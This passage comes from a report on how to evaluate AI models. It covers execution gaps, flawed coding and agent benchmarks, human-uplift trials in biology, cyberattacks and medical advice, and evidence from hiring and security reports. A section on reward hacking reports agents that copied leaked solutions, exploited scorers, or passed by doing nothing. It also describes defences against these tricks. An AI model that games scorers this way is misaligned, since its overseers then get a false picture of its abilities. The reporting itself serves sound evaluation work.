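| The model does not understand the concept | It repeats the same kind of error on new examples, even with a correct statement in the prompt |
| It makes slips in execution | Failures vary between runs and become more common as tasks get longer |
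| It loses track of the situation | An accurate summary of the current state rescues long tasks |
| The test withheld a necessary tool | The gap closes when the model gets the tool |

Llama's below-chance predictions suggest a systematic error, but a reminder corrected many of them, so a complete lack of understanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4's changing results on the puzzles are more consistent with slips. In long tasks, even rare slips can cause a large gap between explaining and doing. An agent that carries out each step correctly 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, however good its plan.

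Weak state tracking may explain why Llama 4 Maverick stayed stuck beside the door, but it was not the main weakness in the banking tests. All 15 models scored at least 17 points higher for keeping track of the situation than for choosing the next action. An automatic system assigned these scores, and it may be easier to score well on one skill than the other. When Guo and colleagues restarted three models from identical saved conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro still broke the bank's rules most often. A general instruction to check the rules did not change the models' ranking, but it was much less specific than the reminder that helped Llama.

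The lack of tools matters most in the modelling contest. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to models "used in isolation", and their common faults included code that would not run. A human contestant would run the code, read the error message and try again, so a fair comparison has to let the model do the same. But tools are not always enough. The agents in Fu and colleagues' tests could act on live servers and still often failed after taking all the right steps.

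The gap is closing for simple tool calls. On tasks that needed tools throughout, DeepSeek-R1 failed to use the right ones after 47% of its correct judgments, compared with 6% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning alone did not close the gap. The gap shows less sign of closing in longer or less familiar work. Models from 2026 still did much worse on the added puzzle tests, and agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were among those that failed to restore servers. These studies used different tasks and measures, so their results do not form a single trend.

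A tester who finds a gap between what a model explains and what it does can look for the cause by repeating the failed task. Suppose a model correctly explains how to change a network port but leaves the service down when it makes the change. The tester could rerun the task unchanged several times, then with the model's own explanation in the prompt, then with a current summary of the system, and then with any tool the model had lacked. If the unchanged runs succeed about half the time, the model probably makes slips, and a buyer could add a check and a second attempt. If the model fails in the same way in every version, its correct explanation was poor evidence that it could do the job.

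## Tests scored by results, and how those results get faked

An outcome check tests a result, such as whether a repaired service answers customers' requests, so fluent prose earns no credit. However, the scorer inspects only a result that the ability usually produces, such as a working program or a changed database. An agent that can produce the same result in some other way also passes.

### What the scorer inspects

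Coding benchmarks usually rely on hidden software tests. In SWE-bench, an agent is given a description of a bug in a real open-source Python project and edits the code. A program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the change broke nothing else. A change can pass the tests without fully fixing the bug, because the tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

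Security exercises often hide a secret string, called a flag, that an agent should be able to read only after breaking into a practice system. Like the six-digit number in the customer record, the flag proves only that the agent obtained it, so an agent that found it in a published solution would pass without showing that it can break in. Other security tests check for the effects of an attack. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that the scorer of one such test, CVE-Bench, counted some mere attempts as successes, which inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

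After a customer-service task, such as changing a flight, a scorer can compare the company's database with the correct final state. The company also wants the agent to follow its rules and leave other customers' bookings alone, but checking one booking doesn't show whether it did. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking records that should not have changed, and accepting every final state that a correct agent could reach.

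In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it would reject the unexplained "standard arguments" that First Proof's referees found in some informal proofs. But the formal statement may not match the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly requires the number to be both even and odd, no number qualifies, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

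Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, therefore have a person compare the assumptions and conclusion of the formal statement with the original, and have Lean check the steps in between. This is much less work than refereeing a whole proof, but formalizing the proofs took much longer than they expected, and they asked readers not to rely on any of them until they had finished. They also point out that a valid formal proof does not show that the accompanying prose proof is correct, since a model could make a mistake in the prose that is absent from the formal version.

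Forecasts offer a different protection, since nobody can memorise the result of an election that has not happened. The tester records the model's probability for each event, waits, and compares it with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

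A forecaster can still get a good Brier score with little insight. If 10% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 10% to every question scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event. Another could copy the odds from a betting market. To measure a model's judgment, a tester has to compare its score with the scores of both forecasters, on enough questions to rule out luck.

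### Ignorance and inability

An agent that fails an outcome check may be unable to do the work, or may only lack a fact it needed. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with "knowledge-gated" tasks that each depend on a short document.

The documents contain private conventions that no agent could work out from the task. In one task, the agent calculates what a product costs to make, and under a rule in the document, it must add 12% for overhead at each level of assembly. If parts costing 100 go through two levels, the right answer is 100 × 1.12² = 125.44. An agent that added 12% only once would get 112, a sensible answer for a company with a different rule.

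Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, attempted each of 15 tasks five times with the document and five times without it. The instructions were identical in both conditions and never mentioned the document. They told the agent to use common conventions if it had no specification, so that it would give an answer and not just decline. Without the document it passed 0 of 75 runs, and with it 51 of 75. The results for individual tasks fall into three groups:

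| Tasks | Passes without the document | Passes with the document |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 4 tasks | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 3 tasks | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Missing information completely explains the failures on the eight tasks. On the four, the agent needed the information but did not use it reliably. On the last three, the agent failed for some other reason, possibly a fault in the task. Tian and colleagues marked all three for revision or removal.

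They also checked that the agent was using the document's content and not just benefiting from extra text. For the costing task, they supplied a document that looked the same but contained three wrong conventions, including 15% for overhead instead of 12%. The agent failed all five runs with this document, but passed all five with the correct version.

Tian and colleagues do not claim that their method separates knowledge from capability, and another of their experiments shows why. Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different agent program, passed only 17 of 75 runs when given the documents, and none of its ten runs on the costing task and a legal task. The researchers then put the document and data for each of these two tasks into an ordinary conversation. In all 20 conversations, Qwen stated the conventions correctly and got the right answer. Its failures as an agent therefore probably came from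 finding files, using tools or formatting its output, rather than from the calculation.

The score of zero without the document is also better evidence about the tasks than about Claude. The researchers designed the tasks to be impossible to guess, and the score shows that they succeeded. An engineer could test the agent on the failing web service in the same way, by withholding the page that lists which port each program uses. If the agent repairs the service only when it has that page, the company needs better documentation, and a more capable model might not help.

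### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues list two conditions that a test of an agent should meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

A customer-service benchmark called τ-bench failed the first condition. In some of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. These tasks made up 38% of the airline set, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

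The do-nothing agent passed all the impossible requests and none of the possible ones, so reporting the two groups separately would have exposed it. An airline would also want to know whether the agent had explained the refusal to the customer, which the database can't show.

Zhu and colleagues combined their two conditions with standards for reporting results to make the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, then applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting standard. Some of the errors were large. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated how often the code was correct by about 31 percentage points because its tests covered too narrow a range of inputs. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of 46 web browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed,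 which lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used AI to search ten popular agent benchmarks for weaknesses. They obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task, then repaired four of the benchmarks so that fewer than 10% of their tasks remained vulnerable. The audit measures what a scorer would accept in the worst case, not how many published scores are false.

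### Code that passes its tests

An agent's code can pass the tests and still be unfit to use, even when the agent has made an honest attempt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated scores with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR roughly estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

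In the larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from projects that SWE-bench draws on reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

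METR adjusted each model's score by dividing its approval rate by the 68%. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automated ones, and about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, so some of what looks like poor work by a model is strictness or inconsistency among reviewers.

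How much the remaining gap matters depends on what is being claimed about the agent. Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, which contradicts the automated score. They rejected others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. An agent that writes such code may still be good at fixing bugs, but a company could not leave it to work alone.

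The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions could close much of it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. METR also made the review easier for the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

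### Tests that reject correct code

The maintainers' reviews exposed changes that passed when they should have failed. OpenAI found many cases of the opposite error, where correct changes fail, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had already screened for faults. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them.

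The most common flaw was that tests required details the description never mentioned. In one case, a correct fix failed unless it used a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

At least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, so an agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

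A model that saw the original fix in training can do better because it may remember the required name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Passing such a problem is better evidence of memory than of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

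OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Yet the leading model had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that checked too little, so a model could pass with an incomplete fix even without cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

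### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainer's judgment into the scoring. For its FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that a solution scores zero if it fails any of a task's blocking criteria, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. The rest of the score depends on factors such as style and readability.

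Some of the criteria cover work that ordinary hidden tests don't check. For example, the agent has to write tests for its fix, and the scorer runs them on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on both the faulty and the repaired code has not detected the bug. Other criteria limit which files the agent may change.

Before they finish a task, task authors also try to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and they write a correct but unusual solution to see whether the scorer rejects it. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of passing bad solutions is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

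Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The gap between them grew from 7 points to 19, so models that look similar on well-specified tasks may differ more when they have to work out what the user would want.

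These percentages are weighted scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. An LLM judge, rather than a maintainer, assesses the code quality of each submission, so some of the weaknesses of graders apply here too. Strict criteria can also fail code that works. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the same warnings as the preferred solution, but it failed a blocking criterion because a future change to the program could have broken it. A maintainer could reasonably object to that, but the failure does not mean that the model could not solve the problem.

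Outsiders cannot easily check the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info".

### Reward hacking and the defences against it

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method without doing the intended task. Agents have more opportunities for it than models that only write answers, because they can run programs and often search the internet. In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported finding several cases in the records of its own agent evaluations. Some agents had found leaked solutions, and others had exploited the scoring method. People confirmed each case. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original human fix online, and METR excluded those runs.

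Faking is therefore still possible with outcome checks, but it relies on faults in the scorer rather than on plausible wording. This is usually an improvement, because a tester can find and repair a scorer's faults before the test begins, as Wang and colleagues did, whereas no one can list every way to write a plausible answer. But the tester has to do that work, and four defences cover most of it.

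The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, as Fu and colleagues did. Any points it earns come from tasks that reward doing nothing. One such run would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.

An uninformed baseline is more demanding. The tester runs a capable agent without something it needs, such as the document in Tian and colleagues' tasks. If the agent passes anyway, the tester investigates. The right baseline depends on the claim. *Automating ML for Science*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods for scientific problems. It compares the agents with a baseline that only tunes the existing methods' settings, since tuning can raise a score without any new idea. It also keeps the final test data away from the agent and has a separate agent calculate the score.

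New test items protect against memorised and leaked answers, but only until they become public or developers train on them. They also need auditing, because a new task is as likely as an old one to have a faulty scorer.

Finally, people should read the full record of a sample of passes to see how the agent got each one. This can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but a small sample easily misses rare ones. If 1% of passes are fake, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 61% chance of finding none, and would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. CAISI therefore recommends using AI to search all the records, with people confirming what it finds. Reviewers should also read some failures, since OpenAI found most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining problems its model had failed.

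## Trials that compare written scores with later results

A hidden test shows within minutes whether a repaired program works. In much other work, the result comes only after a person has acted on what the model wrote. A researcher may spend three months on an experiment that a model suggested, and a patient may use a model's answer to decide whether to call an ambulance. A company can grade a model's repair plans immediately, but it learns how well they work only after its engineers have carried them out.

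If the company records which plans worked, it can check whether higher-graded ones worked more often. Psychologists call this predictive validity. It is the most direct evidence that a written score is valid, because anyone who relies on the score assumes it predicts results. Careful grading and fresh questions make that assumption more plausible but do not test it.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

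In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but they had read only the proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry the ideas out. Each of 43 researchers named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without being told its source. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and experts had written 19. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who did not know the sources either, then reviewed the papers and code. The table gives average scores out of 10:

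| | Model's ideas, before → after | Experts' ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The model's scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures. Its ideas scored higher than the experts' on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards, although the final differences could be due to chance with only 43 projects. The study therefore shows that scores based on the proposals overrated the model's ideas relative to the experts', but it does not show that the model's ideas were worse.

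The early scores were also poor predictors of which individual ideas would succeed. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the experiments was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the experts'. These estimates are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early scores may have had modest predictive value.

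Reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Many had assumed when reading the proposals that the method would work. One called a proposal worthy of any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Some proposals also included things that nobody could deliver or afford, such as a dataset that does not exist. Another proposal planned to have native speakers judge a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. Six of the model's ideas lost their human evaluation in this way, compared with none of the experts', but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

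The researchers spent about 20% longer on the experts' ideas, but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution probably explains little of the gap. The fall in novelty scores is harder to interpret, because an experiment can't make an idea less original. Disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else, or the finished papers may have made similarities to earlier work easier to see. The final scores are still opinions about a written paper, although reviewers now had results to consider. The gap may also differ with newer models or in other fields, since all the ideas were about prompting language models.

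### Running the experiments automatically

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced both the researchers and the reviewers with software. The system writes code for an idea, runs the experiment and returns a measured result. In one task, models looked for better ways to train a small model to solve mathematics problems in a fixed time. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. The best idea, proposed after models had seen the results of earlier ones, reached 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the other task, the best idea cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

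GPT-5 found better ideas when it was given the results of earlier ones than when it produced the same number of ideas without feedback. But training a model directly on the results improved its average idea and not its best, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

Automatic execution also shows that an idea's result depends on which model carries it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned 84% of its own ideas for the mathematics task into working experiments, while GPT-5 did so for only 42% of the same ideas. Someone who had seen only GPT-5's attempts might have concluded that the ideas were at fault.

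Experiments are expensive, so some researchers train models to predict the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well a model could predict which of two ideas would work better, and compared it with panels of five experts. It also tested the model on unpublished projects, whose results the model could not have memorised. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results. These models then predicted the better idea more accurately than much larger models did.

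*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model using predicted results in place of most real ones. A predicted result is also a score on text, so someone has to keep checking the predictions against real experiments. These checks matter more once a model has trained on the predictions, because the model may learn to write ideas that the predictor scores too highly, as the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to persuade human graders.

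### Novices in a laboratory

Other trials test whether people achieve more with a model than without one, a benefit researchers call uplift. If a trial finds no uplift from a model with high written scores, the scores may have overstated the model's ability, the users may have been unable to get or apply good advice, or the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran that summer to test whether such models help beginners do practical work. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, worked on tasks for eight weeks without instruction from staff. Half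 could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

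The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points than about the ratio. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a range from about 9 points worse with models to 6 points better. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without, a 15-point gain that is hard to reconcile with this range. They also had not expected the low completion rates that made the ratio so uncertain.

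There were signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because participants who get further early in a task also tend to be ahead at later steps. Using a statistical model that allows for the order of the steps, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81–96% probability that the models helped people progress, depending on the task. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

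Some of the evidence suggested that the result was partly due to the users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners learn manual techniques best by watching. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. But the participants who used the models most were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

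*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models were also at fault. It looked at one task that began with planning on a computer, where a model should have been useful. The original analysis had recorded 56 participants with models as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, so most failures seemed to come from the practical work.

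According to their notebooks, many participants had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The others might have failed the practical part anyway. But in the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice, so their written test scores had overstated how well they could help with this step.

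Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks. Repeating the trial with current models could show more uplift, but better planning advice would not necessarily give beginners the manual skill to finish.

### Biology and security tasks on a computer

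Uplift was much larger in a study whose tasks participants could finish on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results to compare against, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

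A large ratio can describe a modest improvement. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so participants with models still got most answers wrong. Comparing the ratio directly with those from the laboratory is also unfair, because more than half of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, and no amount of help could have quadrupled that success rate.

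The difference is still what we would expect if models are better at supplying answers than at helping people act on them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a participant could succeed by passing on a model's correct answer. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some participants must have failed to ask for good answers or to recognise them. The study also had only 57 participants, ten of whom did tasks both with and without models.

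The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also describes two earlier OpenAI and RAND studies of written work that found no significant benefit from the models available at the time.

A newer trial suggests that long tasks are difficult even when all the work is on a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people, half of them with models, on simulated attacks for the UK AI Security Institute. The models made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with models than without among novices, and 5 points higher among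 people with technical backgrounds. Novices benefited most at the first steps, as in the laboratory trial.

Safeguards may explain some of the missing uplift. Half of the participants with models had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Active Site had used models without their safety filters, so its results come closer to measuring how much the models could help.

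### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial too large for chance to be a likely explanation. They gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical problems and asked what kind of care the patient needed, from staying at home to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups each used a different model from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search. Each group provided 600 answers. The researchers also put the same questions directly to the models:

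| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used models were no better than the control group at choosing care and were worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

Transcripts show where the advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users who received a relevant suggestion left it out of their final answer.

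The models' suggestions also contributed to these results. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, barely better than a random choice from the models' suggestions. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

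The 94.9% may also overstate the models' ability to identify conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong suggestions didn't lower the score, so a model that named many conditions had more chances to be marked correct. The models did much worse at choosing care, where only one answer was right.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict how well people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to the results of people using those models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results varied much less.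 For most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right kind of care or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks skip a difficult part of the work, because someone has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. Patients often describe their problems vaguely or play them down. On this view, a high benchmark score may correctly measure diagnosis from a prepared case, but it is poor evidence that a model can advise a patient who doesn't know what to mention. The paper proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. Newer models may do this better than those in the trial, and the trial's participants were only imagining that they were ill.

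### Cost and speed

In an essay for METR, an organiser of the Active Site trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That falls between the essay's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Time was a harder constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

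The essay therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using benchmarks to test individual models in between. Adding a model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. If a trial finds that a released model is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer can tighten the safeguards. This isn't possible for a model that anyone can download, so the proposal does not suit such releases. The essay also warns that trials may underestimate what people could achieve with more practice or better tools.

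Benchmarks can be used to estimate competence between trials only if their scores track the trial results. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two for medical exam questions. Even where a trial finds a relationship, it could weaken with a new generation of models, particularly if developers train on questions similar to the benchmark's.

Trials are much cheaper when they don't need a laboratory. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or less than £3,000 in total. At the published rates, the fees for the 43 research projects and their reviews come to roughly $120,000, not counting computing or the organisers' time.

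A trial of repair plans could also be fairly cheap, because a company can make as many copies of a broken web service as it needs. It could randomly assign engineers to work with or without the model and record how many restore the service within an hour. Expert graders would mark the model's written plans without knowing the results. If the highly marked plans led to no more repairs than the others, the company would know not to rely on the marks. To help explain a poor result, it could give a third group plans that had already worked on another copy. Engineers who failed even with those plans would be having trouble carrying out good advice.

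## Records from hiring and software security after fluent text became cheap

Some institutions have evidence like that from a field trial, although they never planned one. They relied on written text, recorded the outcomes, and kept doing both as language models spread. An online marketplace for programmers has records of application letters and the jobs that followed. The volunteers who maintain a widely used program have records of security reports and how many were true.

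### Letters on a freelancing site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes the letter. Employers can't see which freelancers used the tool.

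Galdin and Silbert measured how well a letter fitted its job by having a language model grade it from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned fit, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone, and counted half as much. A letter got no marks for fit if it was nearly identical to another by the same person. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

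| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT and the writing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of getting the job from three extra points | 30–40% | about 10% |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star result from a letter one standard deviation better | about 5 percentage points | none detectable |

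The dollar figures understate the fall, because scores also became more spread out. One extra point was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and $3 afterwards.

The last row is a direct test of predictive validity. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 jobs but is precise enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the old one. Both estimates cover only people who got the job. An employer who hired someone despite a weak letter probably had another reason to hire them, so the letters may have been more informative than these figures suggest.

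Galdin and Silbert also measured how long applicants took between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, and applicants who took longer wrote better-fitting letters and did better work. After ChatGPT, time spent still predicted good work almost as strongly, but a better-fitting letter was no longer a sign that the applicant had spent more time. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

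### A simulated market without letters

The letters may not explain all of those observed changes. Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and language models may have affected which tasks employers outsourced and how well freelancers did them. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which, as in Spence's, effort is less burdensome for able workers. They fitted it to pre-ChatGPT data, then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information.

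In the simulation, employers hire workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. These changes are simulated rather than observed, and the model infers ability from workers' prices and effort, not from a test. The simulation also assumes that letters are worthless, although employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

In the simulation, workers bear most of the losses. Able freelancers tend to need higher pay, so they do badly when employers have little to compare except price. Average wages fall by 5%, while employers gain very slightly because the lower wages more than make up for the weaker hires. An employer in such a market would have little reason to pay for better checks on applicants.

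Other research has found smaller or different effects. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not win them more interviews, because they improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

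### False reports to the curl project

An employer who stops trusting letters can choose by price or reputation instead, but the maintainers of curl have to examine every security report because any of them might be true. Curl is a free program for transferring data across the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). In 2019 the project, which Daniel Stenberg founded, began paying a "bug bounty", a reward for reporting vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could exploit).

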